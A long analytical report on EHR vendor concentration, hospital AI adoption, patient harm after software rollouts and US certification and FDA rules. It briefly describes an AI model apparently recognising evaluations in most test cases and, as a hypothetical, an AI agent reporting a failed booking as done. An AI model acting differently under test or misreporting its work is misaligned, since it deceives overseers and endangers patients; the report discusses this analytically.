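Of hospitals using the EHR from Epic, the leading vendor, 90% had predictive AI, compared with 50% of hospitals using another EHR. The vendor probably explains only part of that gap, because larger hospitals generally use more AI. Epic's shares of hospitals and beds imply that its average hospital is about 1.7 times as large as the average hospital on another EHR.

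The survey also shows which jobs each group of hospitals gives to AI.

| Use of predictive AI, 2024 | Hospitals with AI from their EHR vendor | Hospitals with AI only from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting inpatients' risks | 93% | 87% |
| Recommending treatments | 53% | 16% |
| Scheduling | 67% | 65% |
| Billing | 58% | 73% |

The groups differ most on treatment recommendations. A recommendation is useful only if it appears while the doctor is ordering, and the EHR vendor controls the ordering screen. But many hospitals in the first group also use outside tools, so the table cannot show whose software does each job.

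In a survey of 233 health systems summarized by Moura (2025), more than 70% preferred to get AI from vendors they already used. Redesign Health, a venture firm, surveyed 112 executives at health systems that use Epic. MedCity News (2026) reports that 71% called their organization "Epic-first" and that none preferred outside vendors by default. Their reasons included the value of a single platform (45%) and a preference for standardization (42%), according to Fierce Healthcare's *The AI boom could boost Epic's position, health system execs say*. The result is more believable because Redesign Health backs startups and had no obvious interest in finding such loyalty to Epic.

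Relying on an EHR vendor can slow a hospital's adoption of AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Reliance on EHR vendors' tech roadmap slows down AI progress* describes a survey of more than 60 technology leaders, 74% of whom called reliance on their EHR vendor an obstacle to their AI strategy. Qventus, which sells AI to hospitals, ran the survey and benefits from that result.

### How much room outside suppliers have

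Competition from outside the EHR vendor is clearest in billing. Among hospitals that got no AI from their EHR vendor, the share using AI for billing rose by 60 percentage points in a year, to 73%. Among hospitals that got AI from their EHR vendor, it rose by 15 points, to 58%. Large systems that switched on one tool everywhere account for part of the jump. Still, billing software can work on a finished chart, so it depends less on appearing on the doctor's screen than a treatment recommendation does.

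Outside companies, including Microsoft with DAX Copilot and smaller firms such as Nabla and Suki, also built the early market for ambient scribes. Most Epic hospitals had adopted a scribe before Epic released its own.

Epic now competes directly with companies that sell AI scribes. In August 2025 it announced a built-in scribe and three AI assistants, Art for clinicians, Emmie for patients and Penny for billing staff. It already offered chart summaries and draft replies to patients. *Epic's embedded AI charting advantage*, by the investment research firm Sacra, argues that hospitals can turn on Epic's scribe within their existing workflow, with notes, orders and coding cues flowing into the record. This is a prediction about buyers, and Sacra does not measure the scribe's quality.

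Epic also has a research platform that holds data from 310 million patients, contributed by health systems that opted in. Researchers at Epic and Microsoft have used some of this data to train models that predict a patient's later diagnoses and treatments. Few outside developers could assemble as much data.

Even so, OpenAI connected ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for hospitals and clinics, to Epic in September 2026. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* sets out the steps:

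1. The hospital's Epic team requests OpenAI's app, and OpenAI approves the request.
2. The Epic team enables the app in a test copy of the EHR, where staff try it on invented patients.
3. The team repeats the request and setup for the live EHR.
4. Each clinician signs in with a personal Epic account and can see only the charts that account already allows.

A doctor can then ask what has changed since a patient's last visit and get a summary that points back to the chart. The tool can't edit the record, place an order or message a patient. OpenAI describes the connection as "currently read-only", so this could change.

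OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians judged responses safe in 99.1% of 4,363 ratings, leaving about 39 in which they did not. OpenAI ran the evaluation itself and assessed only the responses, not patient outcomes.

A hospital can now connect a major outside model to Epic records without using Epic's own AI, which is evidence against a closed platform. The likely limit is writing to the record. Federal rules have made reading from an EHR fairly standard, but writing to it still depends much more on what each vendor allows.

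This suggests that through the end of 2028, most Epic hospitals with an AI scribe will use Epic's own, most AI agents that place orders in hospitals will come from the EHR vendor, and billing AI will stay divided among many suppliers. The forecast would be wrong if outside scribes still led at Epic hospitals, if outside agents placed orders at more hospitals than the EHR vendors' agents did, or if one EHR vendor came to supply most billing AI. An FTC order guaranteeing outside tools equal access would make outside scribes and agents more likely to lead.

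### Whether AI adds new lock-in

AI could make an EHR vendor harder to leave, starting with the choice of model. A hospital that gets AI through its EHR usually accepts the language model the vendor picks and the date the vendor replaces it. The hospital may be unable to keep a version it has tested or switch to a better one.

A hospital may also spend months refining prompts, the written instructions that tell a model how to lay out a discharge summary or when to mention a drug allergy. Prompts are plain text, so the hospital can easily copy them if the vendor lets it see them. But wording that works well with one model can work badly with another, so a hospital that switched models would have to test its prompts again.

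Usage logs may matter more. They record which drafts doctors corrected, which alerts they dismissed and what the tool produced each time. A hospital needs that history to judge whether a replacement is better, but loses access to it by switching if the vendor keeps the logs. Switching is also harder because doctors learn which mistakes a particular tool tends to make and would have to learn those of the new one.

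For scribes, these ties look weak so far. In the trial by Lukac and colleagues, doctors used two competing scribes side by side, and Doximity offers a scribe for free. Replacing a tool that only drafts text mostly means installing another and retraining its users. An agent that places orders, books follow-up visits and contacts insurers is harder to remove, because the hospital will have reorganized jobs around it and may no longer have the staff who did that work.

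AI may weaken one older form of lock-in, the expense of moving records between EHRs. Language models could reduce it because they can read notes in almost any layout and sort them into standard fields. Retraining staff and rebuilding connections would still cost money, and someone would have to check the converted records for errors.

### What concentration does to safety

Suppose each EHR vendor has a 5% chance of releasing a seriously faulty update in a given year. With ten vendors of equal size, there is about a 40% chance that at least one does, but a single fault reaches only a tenth of hospitals. With one vendor, the chance falls to 5%, but the fault reaches every hospital. Concentration makes failures rarer and much larger, while the average number of hospitals affected per year stays the same. A failure everywhere at once does more harm than the same number of hospital failures spread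 over time, because patients cannot go to an unaffected hospital nearby.

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted hospitals across the country within hours. Epic's customers have some protection against this kind of simultaneous failure because each runs its own copy of the software with its own settings. But if a vendor hosts a language model centrally for all its customers, a change to the model could reach every hospital that uses it on the same day.

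A dominant vendor can also find problems that no single hospital could. Suppose an AI tool causes one extra serious drug error per 10,000 discharges. A hospital with 10,000 discharges a year would expect one extra error, which it could not distinguish from chance. A vendor with 1,000 hospitals of that size would expect 1,000 extra errors a year. The vendor could also build a test into its software once, so that even a small hospital with no data scientists could run it. In 2024, hospitals using the leading vendor's EHR were more likely than others to report checking their AI for accuracy and bias on their own patients, though this may be because they are larger and have more money.

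The vendor has less reason to publish what it finds about its own product. Outside researchers revealed how poorly Epic's sepsis model performed at one health system. With less competition, fewer customers would leave over bad results.

A vendor that controls connections could also improve safety by requiring every outside AI tool to pass a test before connecting, but the same test could keep competitors out. A fair test would apply published criteria to the vendor's own tools as well, and an outside body would judge the results. Carequality's handling of Epic's complaint against Particle is a partial model. Carequality imposed measures that a judge later found reasonable, but it took about five months to decide and published only a redacted version of its decision.

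## Patient harm and benefit after new software goes live

In 2005, two studies of computerized order entry provided the first widely noticed evidence that hospital software can hurt patients. Four years later, the HITECH Act tied payment to the use of order entry. Later studies found that many hospitals introduced similar software without a rise in deaths, and some recorded fewer deaths.

### Opposite results with the same vendor's software

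In 2002 Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced a commercial order entry system hospital-wide in six days, hoping to reduce errors and deaths. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, found that the death rate more than doubled among children transferred there for specialized care.

| Transferred children | 13 months before go-live | 5 months after |
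|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 1,394 | 548 |
| Died | 39 | 36 |
| Death rate | 2.80% | 6.57% |

At the death rate before go-live, about 15 of the 548 children would have died. After adjustment for other influences on survival, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high after go-live as before (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

The likely cause was delay. Before go-live, doctors could write orders while a child was still on the way, but afterwards they had to wait until the child arrived, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013), an interview with Christopher Longhurst of Stanford's children's hospital. Joseph Carcillo, one of the Pittsburgh researchers, describes other delays in Relias Media's *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality*. An order that took seconds by hand could take 10 to 20 clicks, and doctors could not add orders while the pharmacist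 was working on one. Nurses now had to wait until the order was in the computer before preparing urgent drugs from a nearby dispensing cabinet. MDedge also reports that a nurse had to activate each order and that the hospital lacked working order sets (ready-made groups of orders for common conditions).

The study had no comparison hospital, and five months, unlike 13, can't cover a full year of seasonal illness. Longhurst also says the whole increase came in the first three months. The result is therefore strong evidence of a dangerous period in Pittsburgh, but weak evidence about order entry in general.

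Seattle Children's Hospital went live with the same system in 2003, after its leaders had worked with Pittsburgh's to find out what had gone wrong there. Seattle used standard order sets, let staff get emergency drugs outside the system and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) found no change in deaths in the hospital's intensive care unit over the next 13 months.

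Stanford's children's hospital went live with the same vendor's software in 2007. Its death rate fell by 20% over 18 months, though the confidence interval ran from 0.8% to 40%. Longhurst suggests that one reason was faster delivery of urgent drugs, scans and laboratory tests. Harm from medication did not change significantly, so the error checks that had been the main argument for order entry may have contributed little to the benefit.

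Studies of adults mostly found no effect on mortality. In *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system on the outcome*, 23.4% of intensive care patients died in the unit in the two years before order entry and 20.8% in the year after, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for risk. *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients* also reports no change in mortality at an academic emergency department.

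Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, asked seven experts to explain the Pittsburgh and Seattle results. They called the studies "almost non-comparable" because their designs and rollouts differed so much. Pittsburgh's study covered transferred children, who are especially vulnerable to delay, while Seattle's covered its whole pediatric intensive care unit. Longhurst says more bluntly that "it's not the software, it's how you implement it". He cites a study of more than 60 hospitals in which how well order entry stopped medication errors varied enormously, and the best-performing hospitals used different vendors.

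His conclusion goes too far, because a hospital can prepare order sets and allow emergency exceptions, but the vendor decides whether a doctor can add an order while a pharmacist has the first one open. The Seattle and Stanford hospitals knew which weaknesses to plan around because the Pittsburgh hospital had shared what went wrong there.

### Errors that order entry creates

The other 2005 study, *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors*, describes 22 kinds of error that a teaching hospital's order entry system made more likely. A team led by Ross Koppel at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 261 junior doctors at the hospital, interviewed 32 staff, ran focus groups and watched people at work.

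Some doctors read the pharmacy's stock list as dosing advice. If the pharmacy stocked a drug in 10-milligram tablets, a doctor could assume 10 milligrams was the usual dose. Doctors might need up to 20 screens to see all of one patient's drugs, according to Relias Media's *CPOE leads to other errors if implemented improperly*. Baker's *Health Tech Advance Can Lead to Errors* (2005) reports that they could also order drugs for the wrong patient.

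Critics objected that the team had studied only one site, which no longer used the system, and that the software dated from the late 1960s (American Medical News, 2005). These are good reasons not to apply the study's error frequencies to newer systems. The study also measured risks that staff reported rather than injuries to patients, and it did not subtract the paper-era errors that order entry prevents. Its list of error types remains more useful than its frequencies, since several of those errors reappeared in the 2020s.

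### The first months and the later years

National studies can show whether Pittsburgh was typical. *Adverse inpatient outcomes during the transition to a new electronic health record* (Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena, 2016) compared Medicare patients at 17 hospitals that went live with a new EHR in 2011 or 2012 to patients at 399 other hospitals in the same regions. It reports no significant change in deaths, readmissions or safety events. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the study compared the 90 days before and after go-live and left out hospitals with staggered rollouts.

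The 17-hospital study makes a large, general rise in deaths at go-live unlikely, but it can't exclude a smaller or more concentrated one. The unadjusted death rate rose by 0.41 points, from 6.74% to 7.15%, which could have been chance. If go-live had raised the death rate by the 3.8 points seen in Pittsburgh, but only among the sickest 5% of patients, the overall rate would have risen by about 0.2 points, too little for the study to detect.

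Studies over longer periods tend to find benefits. *The effect of electronic medical record adoption on outcomes in US hospitals* (Lee, Kuo and Goodwin, 2013) compared the two years before and after adoption at 708 hospitals and found slightly lower 30-day mortality. *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality* (Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein, 2018) counted how many EHR functions each hospital had from 2008 to 2013. According to the John A. Hartford Foundation, the sample covered 3,249 hospitals and 30-day deaths among patients aged 65 and over with any of 15 common conditions.

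| EHR functions | Associated change in 30-day mortality, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Each function already in place in 2008 | 0.11 higher at the start |
| Each year that such a function matured | 0.09 lower |
| Each function added during the study | 0.21 lower per year |

By these figures, a function that a hospital already had would offset its initial disadvantage in about 15 months. Small and nonteaching hospitals gained the most.

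The first row compares hospitals with each other in 2008, so it is not evidence of harm at go-live. Hospitals with more functions may have treated sicker patients. The gains also look too large to come from software alone. A hospital that began with ten functions would have cut its mortality by 0.9 percentage points a year, or 4.5 points in five years, a large drop given that about 7% of Medicare patients in Barnett's hospitals died. Hospitals that invested in EHRs were probably improving in other ways too. The Rheumatologist notes that the study was not a controlled experiment.

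New software can cause harm at first and benefit later, so studies covering different periods can reach different results. Suppose a hospital has 200 deaths a year, and go-live raises deaths by 20% for three months and then lowers them by 5%. That means 10 extra deaths at first and about 10 fewer in each later year. A 90-day study would find harm, a 15-month study would find no net effect, and a two-year study would find seven or eight fewer deaths overall. The patients harmed in the first months are not the ones who benefit later, so the eventual benefit does not justify avoidable harm at the start.

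Hospitals that switch from one EHR to another see a similar dip in less serious outcomes. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another* (Miake-Lye, Cogan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 40 publications. In one large system, reports of pediatric medication safety problems rose fivefold and returned to normal after three months. At Intermountain Healthcare, which had hospitals and clinics still on the old EHR for comparison, emergency waiting times rose and recovered within a year. But blood pressure control among patients with diabetes got worse in four regions and recovered in only two, and new patient visits had not recovered by the end of the study.

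Part of the dip comes from having people learn new software while doing their usual amount of work. Rinne, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Practices Supporting Electronic Health Record Transitions*, interviewed 42 clinicians and other staff at four health systems that had recently changed EHRs. All four had booked fewer patients around go-live, and staff universally welcomed the reduction. One urology department freed at least 12 trained colleagues from seeing patients for the first week so they could help everyone else.

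### The Department of Veterans Affairs and its lost orders

The best-documented recent case of harm comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Its new EHR, made by the company now called Oracle Health, went live in October 2020 at a medical center in Spokane, Washington. The software sent orders it could not deliver to a holding place called the "unknown queue", where they could get lost.

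1. A doctor ordered a test or follow-up visit and picked a location from a menu.
2. The menu offered some locations that did not match that type of order.
3. The EHR accepted the doctor's signature, and the order looked complete.
4. The EHR then sent the order to the unknown queue. Staff at the clinic or laboratory never received it, and the doctor got no warning.

By June 2021, VA's new EHR had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders, according to VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022). Staff reported the first lost orders four days after go-live. The inspectors found no evidence that the vendor had given VA usable information beforehand about the queue where these orders went, although users of the software had discussed it online since at least 2014. VA's old EHR would have rejected such an order and alerted the doctor.

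VA clinicians assessed 1,286 events and classified 149 as having harmed patients: 2 major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. In one of the major cases, a doctor ordered psychiatric follow-up for a homeless patient at risk of suicide. The order went into a queue, and nobody scheduled the visit. The patient later called a crisis line with a razor in hand and was hospitalized.

VA's deputy secretary disputed the report, blaming mainly human error. He said the radiology orders, roughly 77% of the total, had not really gone unfilled. The inspectors replied that radiology staff still had to deal with each one. Even without the radiology orders, about 2,500 were left. The argument over human error also matters for AI. A doctor did pick the wrong location, but the menu offered it and the software hid the result.

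Repairs were slow. The vendor began removing the mismatched locations in September 2021 and added a warning in February 2022. In June 2022 a VA official told the inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had found 522 in it that morning.

VA had meanwhile extended the EHR to four more sites. VA OIG (2024) told Congress that when the system reached Columbus, Ohio, in April 2022, inspectors still found safety and usability problems that VA had known about since Spokane. The first five sites had 360 outages, severe slowdowns and malfunctions, which contributed to VA pausing the rollout in April 2023, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026). The pause lasted three years, except for a joint site with the Defense Department near Chicago in March 2024.

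VA resumed its electronic health record rollout in April 2026 at four sites in Michigan (Nextgov/FCW, *VA resumes EHR rollouts at four Michigan medical sites*, 2026). Four medical centers in Ohio and Kentucky followed in June (Olsen, *VA deploys Oracle EHR to 4 medical centers in Ohio, Kentucky*, 2026), and three in Indiana in August (Washington Technology, *VA deploys new EHR at 3 Indiana-based medical facilities*, 2026). That brings the total to at least 17 of VA's 170 medical centers. Alaska's sites were due to go live on October 24 (Shrader, *Alaska VA trains on EHRM, Prepares for Go-Live*, 2026).

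Whether VA has fixed enough is in dispute. By August 2026, VA had not fully addressed 10 priority recommendations on user satisfaction, trouble tickets and independent testing from GAO (2026), the audit office of Congress. By the end of October, an association of VA doctors and dentists had asked Congress for a pause in the new record system until independent reviewers had checked patient safety (Graham (2026), *VA physicians' and dentists' association urges pause in new health record system*). In an unproven allegation, a former Oracle employee says the company laid her off for warning that poor training and unresolved clinical problems could endanger veterans (Oliverio (2026), *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims*).

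VA has its own inspectors, who publish what they find. Most private hospitals do not, so their rollouts may look safer than they were.

### How software errors reach patients

The EHR cases involve five main mechanisms, and each has a counterpart in clinical AI. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Mechanism | In an EHR | In clinical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient or default | A doctor orders a drug in the wrong chart or accepts a preset dose that does not suit the patient | A scribe files a note under the wrong visit, or a doctor accepts an unsuitable suggested dose |
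| Lost order | The EHR sends a signed order to a queue nobody reads | An AI agent's booking fails, but it reports the task as done |
| Copied text | A doctor pastes yesterday's note, including a finding that is no longer true | A summary repeats the old finding, and other AI tools then rely on the summary |
| Downtime | Staff cannot see drug lists or send orders | Staff must do work by hand that they no longer practice |
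| Mismatch with work | Doctors cannot order drugs before a transferred child arrives | A scribe designed for office visits misattributes what several people say on a ward round |

Federal inspectors found that 59% of the hospitals they surveyed had an unplanned EHR outage in 2014, and that about a quarter of those, or roughly one in seven of all surveyed hospitals, had to delay care (Healthcare Dive). An AI scribe outage should do less harm than an EHR outage, because doctors can type their own notes. An outage of AI agents could do more harm if the hospital has cut the staff who used to do the agents' work.

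A mismatch between software and clinical work is also easy to predict. In *Digital solutions in acute medicine*, Subbe, Kinderlerer and Jani (2026) blame poor EHR design on developers who build for work as they imagine it rather than as staff do it. They find that evidence on ambient scribes for ward work is lacking.

Generative AI can invent facts, which is a new kind of error. An EHR can display the wrong patient's allergy, but it does not make one up. Generative AI can write that a patient denied chest pain when nobody asked about it. It can also leave out something the patient said, which is harder to catch because nothing on the screen looks wrong. These errors also don't happen consistently. A tester who picked a mismatched location from the VA menu would have lost the order every time, whereas an AI scribe might draft the same visit correctly nine times and add a false detail the tenth.

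Errors repeated at scale are only partly new, since a single design fault at VA caused thousands of orders to be lost in a queue. AI extends this problem to clinical judgment. Doctors misread symptoms in different ways, each with their own patients, but a model that underrates chest pain in young women may do so at every hospital that uses it. The volume of documents also matters. If 500 doctors each used an AI scribe for 15 visits a day, and 1% of the notes contained a serious uncorrected error, the hospital would add 75 such notes to its records every day.

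### How often AI-drafted notes are wrong

Both DAX Copilot and Nabla made clinically significant errors in their randomized trial. The most detailed count of errors in AI-drafted notes is in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in notes that language models had drafted from consultations. They found that the models had left out 3.45% of the material in the transcripts, and they judged 1.47% of the sentences to contain invented or unsupported content. They rated 44% of those sentences as major errors that could change a diagnosis or treatment if not corrected.

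At those rates, roughly one in every two or three 30-sentence notes would contain an invention, and one in five would contain a major one. But the figures combine 18 experimental set-ups, some much worse than others. Better instructions to the model brought major errors below the rates earlier studies had reported for notes written by people. The researchers worked for Tortus, a company that makes an AI scribe, and tested models that are now old. Current scribes probably invent less, although clinicians may miss a larger share of the remaining errors as errors become rare.

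Notes produced with AI scribes should be compared with notes written by doctors, which also contain mistakes. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes*, Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) surveyed patients who had read their own notes. About one in five reported a mistake, and about 40% of those considered it serious. This doesn't show that scribes are safer, since patients and clinicians count different things as errors. But a hospital needs to know the error rate of its own doctors' notes before it can say whether a scribe has made them better or worse.

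An error in a note harms a patient only if someone acts on it. If an AI scribe wrongly records a drug allergy, the patient might not get the best antibiotic years later, when nobody would connect the harm with the scribe. Error rates are therefore a better early measure of a scribe's safety than deaths or injuries.

### AI tools tested on patient outcomes

Subbe and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that AI tools for alerts were at an early stage, with few high-quality trials. The studies that measure outcomes have more encouraging results than the 2005 studies of order entry.

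Boussina and colleagues (2024) followed 6,217 patients with sepsis in their study of COMPOSER, the sepsis model at UC San Diego Health. After the hospital introduced the model, the in-hospital death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected, a relative fall of 17%, and more patients received the recommended treatment on time. Like the Pittsburgh study, this one had no comparison hospital, so its finding of fewer deaths warrants the same caution as Pittsburgh's finding of more deaths.

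Stronger evidence comes from a randomized trial of 15,965 patients in Taiwan, reported in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024). A model used heart tracings to estimate patients' risk of death, and doctors in the intervention group received a warning when the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the intervention group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The confidence interval only just excludes no effect, so another hospital system should repeat the trial before others rely on the size of the benefit.

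Generative AI has been harder to link to patient outcomes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a language model that reviewed their decisions during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. These clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without the tool, but patient-reported recovery did not clearly differ between the groups. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, so a study may need far more patients to detect a benefit.

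These trials tested tools that advise clinicians, so they provide little evidence about AI agents that act. The history of order entry suggests that the danger of new software depends on whether staff can still do the work another way. Doctors in Seattle could bypass the computer in an emergency, but doctors in Pittsburgh could not. A doctor can ignore an AI warning or delete an AI scribe's draft, so those tools should not increase deaths when they are introduced. Agents that place orders, arrange referrals or book follow-up visits are more like the VA's order system, because a failed step can appear complete.

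This evidence suggests that, by the end of 2028, the first well-documented cases of serious harm from AI agents in hospitals will mostly involve tasks that the agent dropped or sent to the wrong place without telling anyone, rather than bizarre medical decisions. This forecast would be wrong if most published cases involved an agent choosing a harmful treatment, or if a controlled study found that deaths rose in the months after hospitals introduced scribes.

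## Certification and regulation before a product is sold

Two federal agencies can check hospital software in the United States before a hospital buys it. ONC certifies EHRs, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device. Neither check covers faults like the VA's lost orders, which depended on the menus and queues in a working hospital. Much clinical AI now reaches hospitals without either check.

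### What EHR certification tested

Vendors could sell uncertified EHRs, but hospitals and doctors needed a certified one to collect HITECH payments. By 2024 more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Certification covered a list of functions, which had grown to 60 criteria by 2025. A vendor had to attest that its software met the criteria and then pass tests run by an approved body (Becker's Hospital Review, *EHR vendor, executives to pay $155M for allegedly misrepresenting software's capabilities*). To test an allergy check, for example, a tester might open a fictional patient's record that listed a penicillin allergy, order amoxicillin and see whether a warning appeared. Vendors could read the test procedures in advance.

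Passing the certification test showed that a product could display a warning, but not that a hospital would leave the warning switched on or that doctors would heed it. A tester could also confirm that a doctor could sign a referral without finding out whether the clinic received it.

The government tested so narrowly because it was paying for the software and needed to confirm that hundreds of products had the functions it was funding. A laboratory test of functions is quick and the same for every vendor, and no laboratory could reproduce the settings of thousands of hospitals. The danger was that hospitals would take the certificate as evidence of safety.

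### How eClinicalWorks passed without a required function

Certification required an EHR to retrieve any drug code from a complete standard database. Pharmacies and hospitals use these codes to recognize the same drug under different names. The US government alleged that the software of eClinicalWorks, a large Massachusetts vendor, could not retrieve codes from the full database. According to RACmonitor's *eClinicalWorks Not the First EHR Vendor Nabbed by the Feds*, the company instead wrote the 16 codes used in the test directly into its program, so the software passed without the required function.

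The certifying body did not discover this. The case began when Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City, sued under the False Claims Act. The act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for federal money and keep part of the money recovered. The false claims here were the requests for HITECH payments that doctors and hospitals submitted, believing their EHR met the requirements.

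In 2017 eClinicalWorks and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million, of which about $30 million went to Delaney. The settlement also covered allegations that the company had paid customers almost $400,000 in kickbacks for promoting its product. The Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* also describes government allegations that the software sometimes failed to record imaging orders reliably or check for drug interactions.

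eClinicalWorks settled before trial, so no court ruled on the allegations. According to the company's statement in Healthcare Innovation's *eClinicalWorks Will Pay $155M to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*, the investigation centered on technical certification requirements. The American Hospital Association (2017) reported that eClinicalWorks also signed an integrity agreement with the health department's inspector general. The agreement required an independent organization to review the company's software quality controls. Continuing outside review of how the company built its software therefore came from a fraud settlement several years after certification.

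Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Announces Novel FCA Settlement with Leading Electronic Health Record Provider eClinicalWorks* (2017) describes the case as a sign that prosecutors wanted closer scrutiny of EHR software. Prosecution can deter fraud, but it depends on an insider or customer who notices the problem and is willing to sue.

### What a known test can measure

In RACmonitor's *eClinicalWorks $155 Million Settlement*, the health IT consultant Stanley Nachimson compared the case to that of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. Passing a known test is good evidence that a product handles the cases in that test, but it is evidence about other cases only if the developer did not build the product around the test.

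If the tester had drawn 16 codes at random from a database of 10,000, software that held only 16 of them would almost certainly have failed on the first. But a test this small would still miss smaller faults. An EHR that could retrieve 99% of the codes would pass about 85% of the time, and one that could retrieve 90% would pass about 19% of the time. Catching a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 codes.

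Clinical AI makes certification testing harder. A vendor can tune a model to published test cases, and a language model may have learned those cases from its training data without anyone intending it. A certifier would need to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly.

Recent AI models also often consider that they may be under evaluation. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of cases. This differs from the government's accusation that eClinicalWorks altered a product to hide a failure its staff knew about. A model can suspect a test without anyone at the vendor wanting it to, and it may behave no differently as a result. But when a model suspects a test, testers can be less sure that its good behavior will carry over to a hospital ward.

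### Which software the FDA reviews

The FDA regulates medical devices, and software can be a device if its maker offers it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The 21st Century Cures Act took several kinds of software out of that definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exclusion for decision support. In practice the questions run in this order:

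1. **Does the software have a medical purpose?** Scheduling and billing software does not, so it is not a device.
2. **Is it only a patient record?** The Cures Act excludes software that stores, transfers or displays records as a paper chart would, provided that it belongs to a certified EHR and does not interpret the records.
3. **Is it decision support that meets all four conditions in the act?** If so, it is not a device.
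4. **If it is a device, does the FDA enforce the rules for it?** The agency chooses not to for some software, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. For other devices, the level of risk determines whether the maker needs the FDA's permission before selling.

Question 2 made certification, which tests functions, part of the reason EHRs do not need a safety review. Congress may not have intended so large a role for it in 2009.

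The four conditions for decision support are that the software:

- does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns from monitoring equipment;
- displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's history or clinical guidelines;
- supports or gives recommendations to a health professional;
- lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

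A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern. Two programs that give the same advice about insulin can therefore be regulated differently, depending on which data they use.

The FDA published its interpretation of these conditions in 2022. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the interpretation added requirements not in the law and held back useful software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency issued a revised version on January 6, 2026, and replaced it with another on January 29.

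The main change concerns software that offers a single recommendation. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated such software as a device, reasoning that a single answer directs a doctor's decision instead of informing it, as a list of options would. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include a program that suggests a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

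Under the new guidance, FDA oversight still depends partly on how far ahead a program predicts. The FDA will not enforce the rules for a program that predicts a patient's future heart risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts a heart event in the next 24 hours, the FDA treats it as a device and intends to oversee it.

### A sepsis score, a scribe and a chatbot

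The table applies the guidance to three AI tools. These placements are inferences from the FDA's conditions and examples, and the agency could decide differently for a particular product.

| Tool | Likely position | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis score that warns of sepsis within hours | Device that needs FDA review | Little, as long as it predicts an emergency |
| Ambient scribe that drafts a note for the doctor to sign | Not a device | Suggesting a diagnosis, or analyzing the patient's voice for signs of illness |
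| Chatbot that recommends treatment to doctors | Outside FDA review, if the doctor can check the basis for the advice | Reading scans, advising patients directly or acting without the doctor |

Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* interprets the heart-risk example to mean that software predicting imminent events is a regulated device. That would include sepsis scores, since sepsis can kill within hours. The FDA authorized a sepsis tool from Prenosis in 2024, but hospitals ran Epic's sepsis model for years without FDA review, so a tool that legally counts as a device has not necessarily been reviewed. Many hospitals also build their own scores, and those they never sell may not get outside review either.

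How the FDA treats an AI scribe depends on how far the scribe goes beyond the conversation. *FDA Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guide* (Chen, 2026) describes examples of documentation tools added in the new guidance. In one, software turns a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis, and the FDA will not enforce device rules as long as the radiologist reviews and finalizes the draft. If the software analyzes the scan itself, the FDA oversees it. A scribe vendor that adds suggested diagnoses or billing codes to its notes would need to check the guidance again after each update.

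The chatbot is the hardest to classify. The antibiotic example suggests that the FDA would not regulate it as a device, but the guidance also expects recommendations to come from well-understood and accepted sources, and a language model draws on a very wide mix of text. It can cite a guideline that did not produce its answer. A chatbot that advises patients directly does not qualify for the exclusion, because the Cures Act's conditions refer to health professionals. CITI Program says that decision support software for patients and caregivers is generally considered a device.

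The fourth condition assumes that a doctor who can check a recommendation will do so. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists had the images in front of them and still followed many wrong suggestions. A tool can therefore meet the legal condition even if doctors rely on its recommendations without checking them. The FDA can hardly regulate how carefully each doctor reads, but doctors' failure to check makes the condition a weaker reason to skip a safety review.

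### The 2024 rule on information about AI

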